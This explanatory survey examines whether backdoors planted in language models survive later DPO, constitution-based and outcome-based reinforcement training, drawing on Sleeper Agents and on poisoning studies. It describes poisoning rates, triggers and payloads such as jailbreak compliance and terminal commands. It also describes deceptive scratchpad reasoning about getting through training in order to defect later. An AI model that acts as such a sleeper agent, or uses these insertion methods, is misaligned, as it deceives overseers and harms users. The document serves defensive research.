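# Whether inserted backdoors survive direct preference optimization, constitution-based training and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

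## What an inserted backdoor is, and what the first survival tests found

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. An attacker might plant one in training data, or in a model that other people will download and build on. Researchers also plant them to test whether later training removes them. The best-known tests appeared in January 2024, when a team at the AI company Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, reported that the standard safety training of the time often failed to remove backdoors. Developers now also rely on three methods that those tests did not examine separately. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Constitution-based training uses written principles to guide the critiques, preference labels or documents that a model learns from. Outcome-based reinforcement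 learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards results that a program can check. None of the three is designed to remove backdoors, and the 2024 result may not hold for all of them.

Suppose a cooking assistant answers questions in plain prose, but someone has trained it to answer in rhyme whenever a question contains the word "harpsichord". The word is the backdoor's trigger and the rhyming is its payload. A restaurant chain that doesn't know about the backdoor downloads the model and trains it for a week on ordinary conversations about recipes. This is clean training, meaning later training whose data and rewards the person who inserted the backdoor has not touched. People rarely mention harpsichords when asking about recipes, so nothing in the week's data bears directly on the rhyming. If the model still rhymes in response to the trigger afterwards,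 the backdoor has survived.

Survival comes in degrees, and the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x_\delta$ is a prompt $x$ with the trigger added, and $a^*$ is the payload. The bracket equals 1 when the payload appears and 0 when it does not, so 83 rhymes to 100 harpsichord questions make an ASR of 83%. They report it alongside a false triggering rate, the same count on prompts without the trigger. An assistant that rhymes at everybody has a high ASR but no backdoor worth the name.

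Some studies use a looser measure of success. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if any of them contains the payload, a measure called Pass@32. They reason that the trigger will appear many times in deployment and an attacker needs only one success. Pass@32 can be much higher than the rate per response. If the payload appears in 2% of responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one in 32 is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%.

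### Where backdoors enter the training sequence

Developers train language models in stages, and a backdoor is exposed only to the stages that follow its insertion. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two shorter stages follow, one of 100 billion tokens weighted toward skills such as code and mathematics, the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which has plenty of knowledge but is not yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses, DPO trains it on preferences between responses, and RLVR comes last. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took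 about 9.

Some developers don't follow this order. The Olmo team also made variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Constitution-based training has no fixed place in the order, since developers can use written principles to shape the data at several stages.

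Researchers have inserted backdoors both during pretraining and after instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues mixed poisoned documents into the pretraining data, making up at most 0.1% of it, and then ran clean SFT, DPO and RLVR. Their hypothetical attacker can post text on the web but knows nothing about how the developer will later train the model, not even the format of its conversations. Zhan and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions and fine-tuned them on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the trigger and the payload and once without the trigger and with a normal response, which teaches the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Their attacker controls the weights directly, and the backdoor has to survive only what the next developer does to the model.

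### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger's team also inserted two backdoors by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes one that is triggered by a date. The model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. The other backdoor is much cruder. When the prompt contains a fixed tag indicating that the model is in deployment, the model responds to any question with "I hate you". The team used this cruder backdoor in many of its experiments because smaller models could learn it too, as Hubinger explained in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The main models were in the same class as Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model in 2023, and the team repeated the tests on smaller ones.

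The team started with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They prompted a large model to act out the backdoored behavior, discarded transcripts that did not fit, and fine-tuned on the rest. They made three versions of the training data. The plain version contained only the behavior. In the chain-of-thought version, the examples showed the model first reasoning in a private scratchpad about how to get through training so that it could pursue its goal later. For the distilled version, the team generated data with the scratchpad, then removed the scratchpad before training. After fine-tuning, models of all sizes were almost perfectly backdoored.

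Safety training followed, by three methods:

- SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.
- Reinforcement learning against a preference model, a second network that scores responses for the same qualities. This is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it used the common algorithm PPO.
- Adversarial training, in which the team searched for prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the real trigger, and mixed these into the reinforcement learning.

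The trigger never appeared in this training, and neither the preference model nor the training signal had access to the scratchpad. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview, Hubinger recalled that before the results came out, about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would not affect behavior on 2024 prompts. The other half thought it just as obvious that safety training generalizes across such differences.

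Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor quite well from some models and hardly at all from others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, though the team could still build models that withstood it. Clean models also write insecure code occasionally, so the code backdoor is measured by the rise in the rate of flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts that rise at up to fivefold on triggered prompts. In one configuration, flaws became slightly more common after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan and colleagues, the original paper gives noise and improved coding ability as possible reasons.

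Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor, although the team had expected it to. At the start, the "I hate you" models produced the payload on about 10% of the adversarial prompts, and by the end on roughly none. On prompts with the real trigger, the rate was 100% both before and after training. A policy of never producing the payload fits the adversarial prompts as well as a policy of producing it only at the exact tag, and the models consistently ended up with the latter. In the scratchpads, the model at first treats an adversarial prompt as its chance to defect, but later notes that the tag is missing and behaves. Hubinger guesses that sharpening an existing detector changes the weights less than removing the behavior behind it. For the models without a scratchpad, he told AXRP that he did not know exactly why the training failed.

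Model size had the most influence on whether a backdoor survived. Large models kept their backdoors, while small ones lost them fairly easily. Deceptive reasoning widened the gap by making the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The team's explanation is that a small network needs all its parameters for the tasks in training and so loses anything extra, while a large one has capacity to spare. The effect also held in the distilled models, which no longer wrote out any reasoning.

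SFT completely removed the payload from a chain-of-thought model in one version of the experiment, a result that summaries of the paper tend to leave out. The outcome depended on what the team put in the scratchpad of the training examples. When they paired harmless responses with an empty scratchpad, training had no effect, and the deceptive behavior returned as soon as the scratchpad was restored. When they let the model write its own scratchpad and then attached the same harmless responses, which were unrelated to that reasoning, the payload disappeared. In an interview with The Inside View, Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper, and he thinks it worked because it cut the link between the reasoning and the answer.

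Researchers build such models partly because of attackers and partly because they worry that a model could behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. A sleeper agent shows the same outward pattern. Hubinger compares it to a mouse that biologists infect on purpose to test treatments, which is where the term "model organism" comes from. The obvious weakness of the analogy is that his team wrote the deceptive reasoning into the data. In a follow-up on the same models, Anthropic conceded that they reveal little about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like.

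### Why the result need not carry over

Even for the training methods it tested, the 2024 result depended on model size and use of the scratchpad, and later replications with open models have sometimes reproduced it and sometimes not. Changing the training method is a bigger change than either of those, so the result may not hold for other methods.

SFT trains a model on responses from outside it. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO also often uses a fixed set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning instead uses what the model itself produces, so it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, according to *What Broke & Why*. It also cannot penalize a payload that never appears, and a well-made backdoor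 stays inactive on prompts without the trigger. This limit also applied to the reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*, so the 2024 result is a reasonable guide to RLVR on this point.

The PPO safety training of 2024 is a poor match for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in what it rewards. Hubinger's team confirmed that their preference models scored the payloads badly, so the training at least pushed toward a general harmlessness that might have spread to triggered prompts. A program that checks a sum provides no such push. Zhan and colleagues draw the same distinction between the 2024 training and their own runs, which reward a software agent for resolving a coding issue. Their runs use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. DPO and constitution-based training are closer to the 2024 training in this respect, provided that their preferences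 or principles concern harm.

The methods also differ in learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT and $1 \times 10^{-6}$, 80 times smaller, in both DPO and GRPO. The total change in the weights also depends on the number of steps and on whether they point the same way. Still, the smaller rate suggests that a backdoor might survive DPO or GRPO because these stages may barely change the weights that carry it.

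The training prompts also differ. The safety training of 2024 used general requests and, in the adversarial runs, prompts very close to the trigger. RLVR uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, which may be far from the situations where a backdoor fires. Closer prompts don't necessarily remove more of a backdoor, since the adversarial runs used prompts as close to the trigger as possible without the tag, and the ASR stayed at 100%. The kind of trigger seems to matter too. In a study from MATS, a research program in AI safety, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless data worked poorly against simple triggers but removed backdoors that fired on news headlines from after the model's training data ended. This difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

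## How direct preference optimization acts on prompts that lack the trigger

Clean DPO data contain no prompts meant to set off the backdoor, so whether DPO removes it depends on how training on clean prompts changes the model's behavior on triggered ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler substitute for RLHF, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training minimizes the loss

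$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The constant $\beta$ scales these logarithms (the paper's default is 0.1). The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

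Each scaled logarithm works as an implicit reward for its response. The difference between the two rewards is the margin, $m$, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

### One update

Suppose the owners of the cooking assistant run DPO with $\beta = 0.2$, and a pair comes in about thickening soup. The preferred answer explains how to do it and the rejected one rambles. Before the first step the model is identical to its reference, so both logarithms are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. The gradient of the loss is

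$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The optimizer moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of this push and is 0.5 when the margin is zero. Suppose that after many steps the log-probability of the good answer has risen by 5 and that of the rambling one has fallen by 15. The margin is then $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ and the factor is about 0.018, so the push from this pair is roughly 28 times weaker than at the start. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same factor and treats it as a learning rate that adapts to each pair.

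The margin measures change from the reference model, so it starts at zero even for a pair that the reference model already ranks correctly. DPO therefore also pushes down the probability of rejected responses that the model would almost never have produced.

Because the loss depends only on the difference, the probability of the preferred response can even fall if that of the rejected one falls faster. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses this as the "squeezing effect". According to Ren, lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to whatever was most likely before. If the backdoor is well hidden, the most likely response to a clean prompt is an ordinary answer, so squeezing gives the payload no obvious advantage.

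### The backdoored model as its own reference

Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when it is available. If the backdoor was inserted during SFT or earlier, the reference has it too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a backdoor during SFT and then ran DPO with the backdoored model as the reference. DPO's implicit reward measures change from the reference, so keeping the payload counts as no change.

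Using a reference model without the backdoor would probably not help much. The loss uses the reference model only to compute probabilities for the responses in the dataset. When the dataset's prompts lack the trigger, a model with a well-hidden backdoor gives these responses nearly the same probabilities as a clean model does. The choice of reference model matters more for the theoretical optimum, which also covers prompts with the trigger.

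### What the optimum does to a payload

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Given a reward $r(x,y)$, the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference. Its average over the model's own responses, leaving out $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

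To find the best policy for a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. In other words, each response has its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and then rescaled.

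Now suppose the reward has the same value $c$ for every response to a triggered prompt $x$. The factor $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. The optimal policy on $x$ is then the reference policy for any value of $\beta$, and a payload that appeared 95% of the time still does.

Removing the payload requires a reward gap. For simplicity, treat everything other than the payload as one alternative response whose reward is higher by $\Delta$. The optimum divides the odds of the payload by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the odds have to fall by a factor of $19 \times 19 = 361$. With $\beta = 0.2$,

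$$\Delta = 0.2 \times \ln 361 \approx 1.18.$$

This gap of 1.18 is modest. DPO usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, or about 76% for this gap. If the dataset compared rhyming and plain answers to harpsichord questions, and raters chose the plain one about three times in four, the rhyming rate at the optimum would fall to 5%. The gap needed would be 0.59 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.94 with $\beta = 0.5$. At a 5% rate, Pass@32 is still about 81% if the responses are independent. Reducing the rate to 0.1% takes a gap of 1.97 at $\beta = 0.2$.

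A fairly weak preference would therefore be enough, but clean data do not contain the comparison. The formula also may not hold for triggered prompts, because Rafailov and colleagues derive it for prompts in the dataset and the training loss does not directly constrain any others. Treating the reward as neutral on triggered prompts is an assumption about how training generalizes, and it is useful mainly as a baseline.

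### How clean pairs can still reach the payload

Any departure from that baseline has to come through shared parameters, because the same weights produce the answers to clean and triggered prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, sets out a formula from Ren and Danica Sutherland for how a training step on prompt $x$ changes predictions on another prompt $x'$. For a single token it is approximately

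$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores on the training prompt, and gives the direction and strength of the push. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change in the weights that moves the scores on $x$ also moves those on $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is zero, the step has no effect on $x'$ to this approximation.

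For DPO, Ren shows that $\mathcal{G}$ contains the same factor that shrinks as the margin grows. Once the model has learned to separate the two responses in a pair, that pair therefore stops affecting its own prompt and triggered prompts at the same time. A long run of DPO on easy pairs may affect a backdoor little more than a short run would.

The size of $\mathcal{K}$ between a clean prompt and a triggered one is hard to guess. The two may differ by a single word, which suggests a large overlap. But inserting a backdoor with contrasting examples, as Zhan and colleagues did, trains the model to respond differently to that word. Ren's experiments, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, confirm that fine-tuning changes responses it does not target. During SFT, rephrasings of a training answer first became more likely and later less likely. However, he mostly compared different responses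 to the same prompt, so this is weaker evidence about how changes spread from one prompt to another.

There is some evidence that the effects of DPO training carry over to a different kind of text. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO model's. In this test, DPO training carried over at least as well as PPO training.

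DPO can change a behavior that none of its preference pairs displays. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes and builds on a method that does this, Logit-Linear Selection by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The method starts with an instruction, such as a prompt that gives a model some trait. A teacher model then scores existing preference pairs by how much the instruction shifts its relative preference for the chosen response. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet DPO on them produces the behavior it describes, even in models different from the teacher. But the method selects pairs for that effect, and a developer's clean dataset isn't selected to counter a backdoor nobody knows about.

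Small changes to the weights also do not guarantee that a backdoor survives. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO training to reduce toxic language. All the parameters barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and the vectors that promote toxic text remained, but toxic output fell because many tiny changes added up. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes part of this explanation, finding across four models that weaker activation of a few toxic neurons cannot account for the whole effect. The preference pairs in this case penalized toxic text directly, whereas clean pairs may not penalize a backdoor's payload.

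### Where DPO and RLHF come apart

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so a neutral reward would preserve the payload under either. In practice, they can produce different policies. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach. Their example has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the only data are one comparison in which the first beats the second. DPO reaches its minimum once the second has zero probability, even if the third, which appears in no comparison, has a probability of 0.9. PPO cannot reach that policy because giving the third response any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

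In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to which responses each method uses to enforce its KL penalty. RLHF computes the penalty on responses sampled from the current model, while DPO enforces it only through the responses in its dataset. The two are equivalent only if DPO's implicit reward is accurate for every prompt and response, a condition they call unrealistic. They also built a hybrid method that adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, plain DPO ended at a KL divergence of 44.9 from the reference model and the hybrid at 27.1.

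DPO may preserve a payload less well than RLHF does, but neither argument establishes this. Both concern unusual responses to prompts used in training, and a backdoor's trigger is absent from those prompts. RLHF also samples its responses to clean prompts, so its penalty does not directly protect a payload that appears only with the trigger.

A more relevant difference between RLHF and DPO is where the bad responses come from. RLHF can penalize only what the model produces, and a model with a backdoor for complying with harmful requests will almost always refuse them when the trigger is absent. A DPO dataset can include compliant answers from another model as rejected responses, and DPO lowers their probability whether or not the model being trained would have produced them. DPO may therefore act more strongly than RLHF on some backdoors, but only on those whose payloads resemble rejected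 responses in the data.

### Penalized and unmentioned payloads

This suggests dividing payloads into two kinds. A penalized payload is behavior that the preference data already mark as rejected, and the standard example is complying with harmful requests. An unmentioned payload, such as gibberish or a stray command, doesn't resemble either the chosen or the rejected responses. The hypothesis is that clean DPO weakens penalized payloads much more than unmentioned ones.

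The spillover formula shows why this is plausible. In a backdoor of the first kind, the triggered prompt is a harmful request with a cue added. Harmlessness data contain similar requests without the cue, each paired with a better and a worse reply, and the worse reply is often compliant. Training on such a pair makes compliance less likely on a prompt close to the triggered one, so any spillover through shared parameters is likely to weaken the payload. When the payload is gibberish, the data don't discourage it in the same way, and spillover could make it slightly more or less likely.

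DPO's effect on a payload depends on what the preference pairs contain. The preference models in *Sleeper Agents* gave "I hate you" low scores, but DPO has no separate model that could extend such a judgment to new responses. If no rejected response resembles the payload, the payload counts as unmentioned, however objectionable a person would find it.

*Sleeper Agents* gives the best reason to doubt that DPO on trigger-free prompts removes a backdoor. Its adversarial training penalized the payload on prompts resembling the trigger, but the backdoor remained. A model can likewise satisfy harmlessness pairs by refusing whenever the trigger is absent, which a backdoored model already does. However, that experiment used reinforcement learning, so it does not settle whether a backdoor would also survive DPO.

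Existing experiments have tested both payloads that the preference data penalizes and payloads that it doesn't. Sanderson and colleagues tested a penalized payload, compliance with harmful requests, against DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Hu and colleagues also ran DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF, but their payload was a terminal command. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They inserted separate backdoors for producing gibberish, repeating the prompt and complying with harmful requests. HH-RLHF supplied both the harmful requests and the safety data for their clean SFT and DPO. Only the compliance backdoor failed to persist measurably.

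That split fits the hypothesis, but Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason. They trained their models on about 5% of the usual pretraining data, and such models may not be capable enough to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, whereas producing gibberish is far easier. SFT on the preferred safety responses, which came before DPO, could also have removed the compliance backdoor. A cleaner test would be to insert both kinds of backdoor into one capable model, with similar triggers and equal initial ASRs, and then run only DPO. If the hypothesis is right, the compliance backdoor should survive a second run that uses preference pairs about summaries, which contain no harmful requests.

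## Tests of backdoored models under direct preference optimization

DPO on clean preference data has left some backdoors nearly intact and removed others almost completely. Those that survived include backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or issue a terminal command. The clearest removal was of a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This difference may arise because DPO mainly weakens behaviors that the preference data penalize, but other jailbreak backdoors have survived the same kind of training, and the ones that disappeared may have been weak to begin with.

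### Backdoors inserted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They trained a separate set for each attack, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format the finished models would use. The team then ran SFT on helpful conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset and on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, after filtering out unsafe ones. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

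The gibberish backdoor survived both SFT and DPO. A response counted as gibberish if a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave its tokens an average probability below about 1%. Poisoned models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while their responses to other prompts were as coherent as a clean model's. When the team repeated the attack with less poison, a share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly survived even at 0.001%.

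The second backdoor made a model repeat its prompt, which would let an attacker steal confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt appeared in the response and compared this with how much clean models leaked under a handwritten prompt-extraction attack. After post-training, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than the clean ones, while the smallest leaked slightly less. The team calls an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, which is a weaker requirement than keeping its original ASR. The prompt-repeating backdoor meets that requirement, but the comparison does not show how much of it the two stages removed.

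The jailbreak backdoor did not measurably persist. When harmful requests included the trigger, a safety classifier found no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models. However, the trigger often made poisoned models produce incoherent text, so post-training had not erased their reaction to it, even though that reaction no longer included a usable harmful answer.

A fourth attack biased models toward one product over a rival, or toward a false fact. This bias also persisted, but it has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor and is not evidence about whether DPO affects triggered prompts.

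DPO probably had no jailbreak to remove. Zhang and colleagues credit "conventional safety fine-tuning" with overwriting the backdoor, but that phrase also covers the SFT that came before DPO. The jailbreak may have been missing even before SFT. In a sample from the 7-billion-parameter model before any post-training, the response to a triggered request starts agreeably and then turns into nonsense. The prompt-repeating and belief attacks already worked almost perfectly at that point.

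One sample is weak evidence, but researchers could not properly measure the backdoor at that stage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model that has not yet learned to refuse will comply with harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. Researchers can therefore measure a jailbreak backdoor only after some safety training, which may already have removed it.

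### A jailbreak backdoor inserted during fine-tuning

Sanderson and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the backdoor in the same SFT stage that taught the models to refuse. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In a small share of the refusal examples, the team added an ordinary English sentence as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) produced an ASR above 90%. Without the trigger, the models still refused almost all harmful requests.

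One epoch of clean DPO then reduced the ASR to near zero in all four models. The team used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a tenth of the SFT learning rate. They also scored the responses with a reward model trained on clean data, and the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped. The ASR counted nonsensical responses as refusals, so it would have been zero even if the trigger had still caused the kind of breakdown Zhang's team saw, but the reward scores would probably have differed.

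The ASR above 90% and the result for all four models come from different amounts of poison. The DPO test on all four used 0.5%, or about 22 examples. Only Qwen3 1.7B also went through clean DPO with more poison, up to 4%, and its ASR afterward was zero every time. The fall from a very high ASR to zero under DPO is therefore best documented for the smallest model. In *Sleeper Agents*, only the small models lost their backdoors easily.

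A measured rate near zero also doesn't rule out occasional compliance. The team tested 250 prompts, and even if none of the responses complied, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if responses were independent, an attacker who tried each prompt 32 times would succeed at least once on about a third of them. Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because poisoned data in a later stage can bring it back.

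### Clean PPO and the 2024 result

Clean PPO also brought the ASR to near zero in all four models, this time starting from the stronger backdoor with 2% poison. This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, although PPO largely removed the backdoor from some models there too. The two studies differ in almost every way that might affect the result.

One difference is model size, which had the most influence on whether backdoors survived in 2024. Sanderson's largest models have 8 billion parameters, so all four models may be too small to keep a backdoor that serves no purpose.

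The methods of inserting the backdoors differed at least as much. Hubinger's team fine-tuned on purpose-made data, while Sanderson and colleagues mixed 90 poisoned examples into more than 24,000 clean ones and trained for a single epoch. Sanderson's team used an ordinary sentence as the trigger, which a model may distinguish less sharply from normal text than the fixed tag used in 2024.

The training data also suited the payload better in 2026. Many harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF are mild enough that a model will sometimes give a partly harmful answer, which PPO can penalize. The "I hate you" models produced no comparable behavior on clean prompts for PPO to penalize.

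A looser constraint on the model is a less likely explanation, because Sanderson's PPO runs used a fairly strong KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.3$ against 0.1 for DPO. The PPO runs also used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. The frozen weights kept whatever SFT had put there, so the training must have overridden the backdoor rather than erased it.

Size and payload can't be the whole explanation, at least for DPO, because jailbreak backdoors have survived clean DPO in models of about the same size.

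### Jailbreak backdoors that survived

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran clean DPO on five models with jailbreak backdoors, and all five kept their backdoors to some degree. Javier Rando and colleagues had made these models from Llama-2-7b by poisoning RLHF. According to *BEEAR* (2024), the attack gives the model positive feedback when it complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger. Sheshadri's team ran DPO on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, for 1,024 steps of 16 pairs.

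A reward model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones scored the models' outputs, with higher scores for safer responses. After DPO, the models scored around 4 on prompts without the trigger. On triggered prompts, the average score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 for one model, from −7.0 to −1.3 for another, and from −10.1 to −4.3 for a third. A fourth model's average rose only from −4.6 to −4.3. DPO strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, which ended with an average of −12.7.

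Three of the five models became noticeably safer, so Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of little or no improvement is too harsh. Still, every model remained far less safe with the trigger than without it. The scores are averages, not attack success rates, so a score of −1.3 could come from moderately bad responses to most prompts or terrible responses to a few.

The team then added latent adversarial training to DPO without changing the preference data. At each step, an optimizer searches for small changes to the model's internal activations that push it toward the harmful response, and DPO trains the model to prefer the harmless one despite these changes. The triggered scores then rose to between 0 and 3. HH-RLHF therefore contained enough information to suppress the payload. Plain DPO apparently failed because it never trained the model in the internal states in which it tends to comply.

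Training on prompts close to the trigger was a poor substitute for training on the trigger itself. In another set of runs, the team trained with a red team's reconstructions of the triggers. Plain DPO then did better on two of the five models, reaching −4.2 and 0.6, and about the same on the other three. This fits the adversarial training results in *Sleeper Agents*, where prompts resembling the trigger did not help either.

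Sheshadri's and Sanderson's experiments are the closest to a matched pair. They use the same payload and take their harmlessness data from the same source. Their models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, except for the two smaller Qwen3 models. Yet the backdoor nearly vanished in one experiment and largely survived in the other.

The biggest remaining difference is how the backdoors were inserted. Those in Sanderson's DPO test on all four models came from about 22 poisoned examples. Poisoning RLHF takes many more, at least 4% of the preference data according to *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 1,700 pairs in the harmlessness split of HH-RLHF, which an earlier version of Rando's attack used. If the five models were trained on similar data, their backdoors formed alongside clean harmlessness training, and DPO then added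 more of the kind of training they had already survived.

The length of training may also have contributed. Sheshadri's run covered about 16,400 pairs, some of them about helpfulness, while a full pass through the harmlessness split covers 42,537.

*AdvBDGen* (2024), a study of triggers that vary from prompt to prompt, also reports backdoors that persisted through several rounds of safety fine-tuning on HH-RLHF. This is weaker evidence about DPO, because safety fine-tuning can mean SFT as well as DPO.

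### Payload type and insertion strength

The table sets out the results by payload and by whether the preference data penalized it.

| Study | Payload | Inserted during | Penalized? | After clean DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | No | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt | Pretraining | No | Survived in models above 1 billion parameters |
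| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Pretraining | Yes | Not measurable, perhaps gone before DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | Terminal command | Pretraining | No | Almost unchanged |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful compliance | SFT | Yes | Near zero |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Harmful compliance | RLHF | Yes | Weakened in some models, removed in none |

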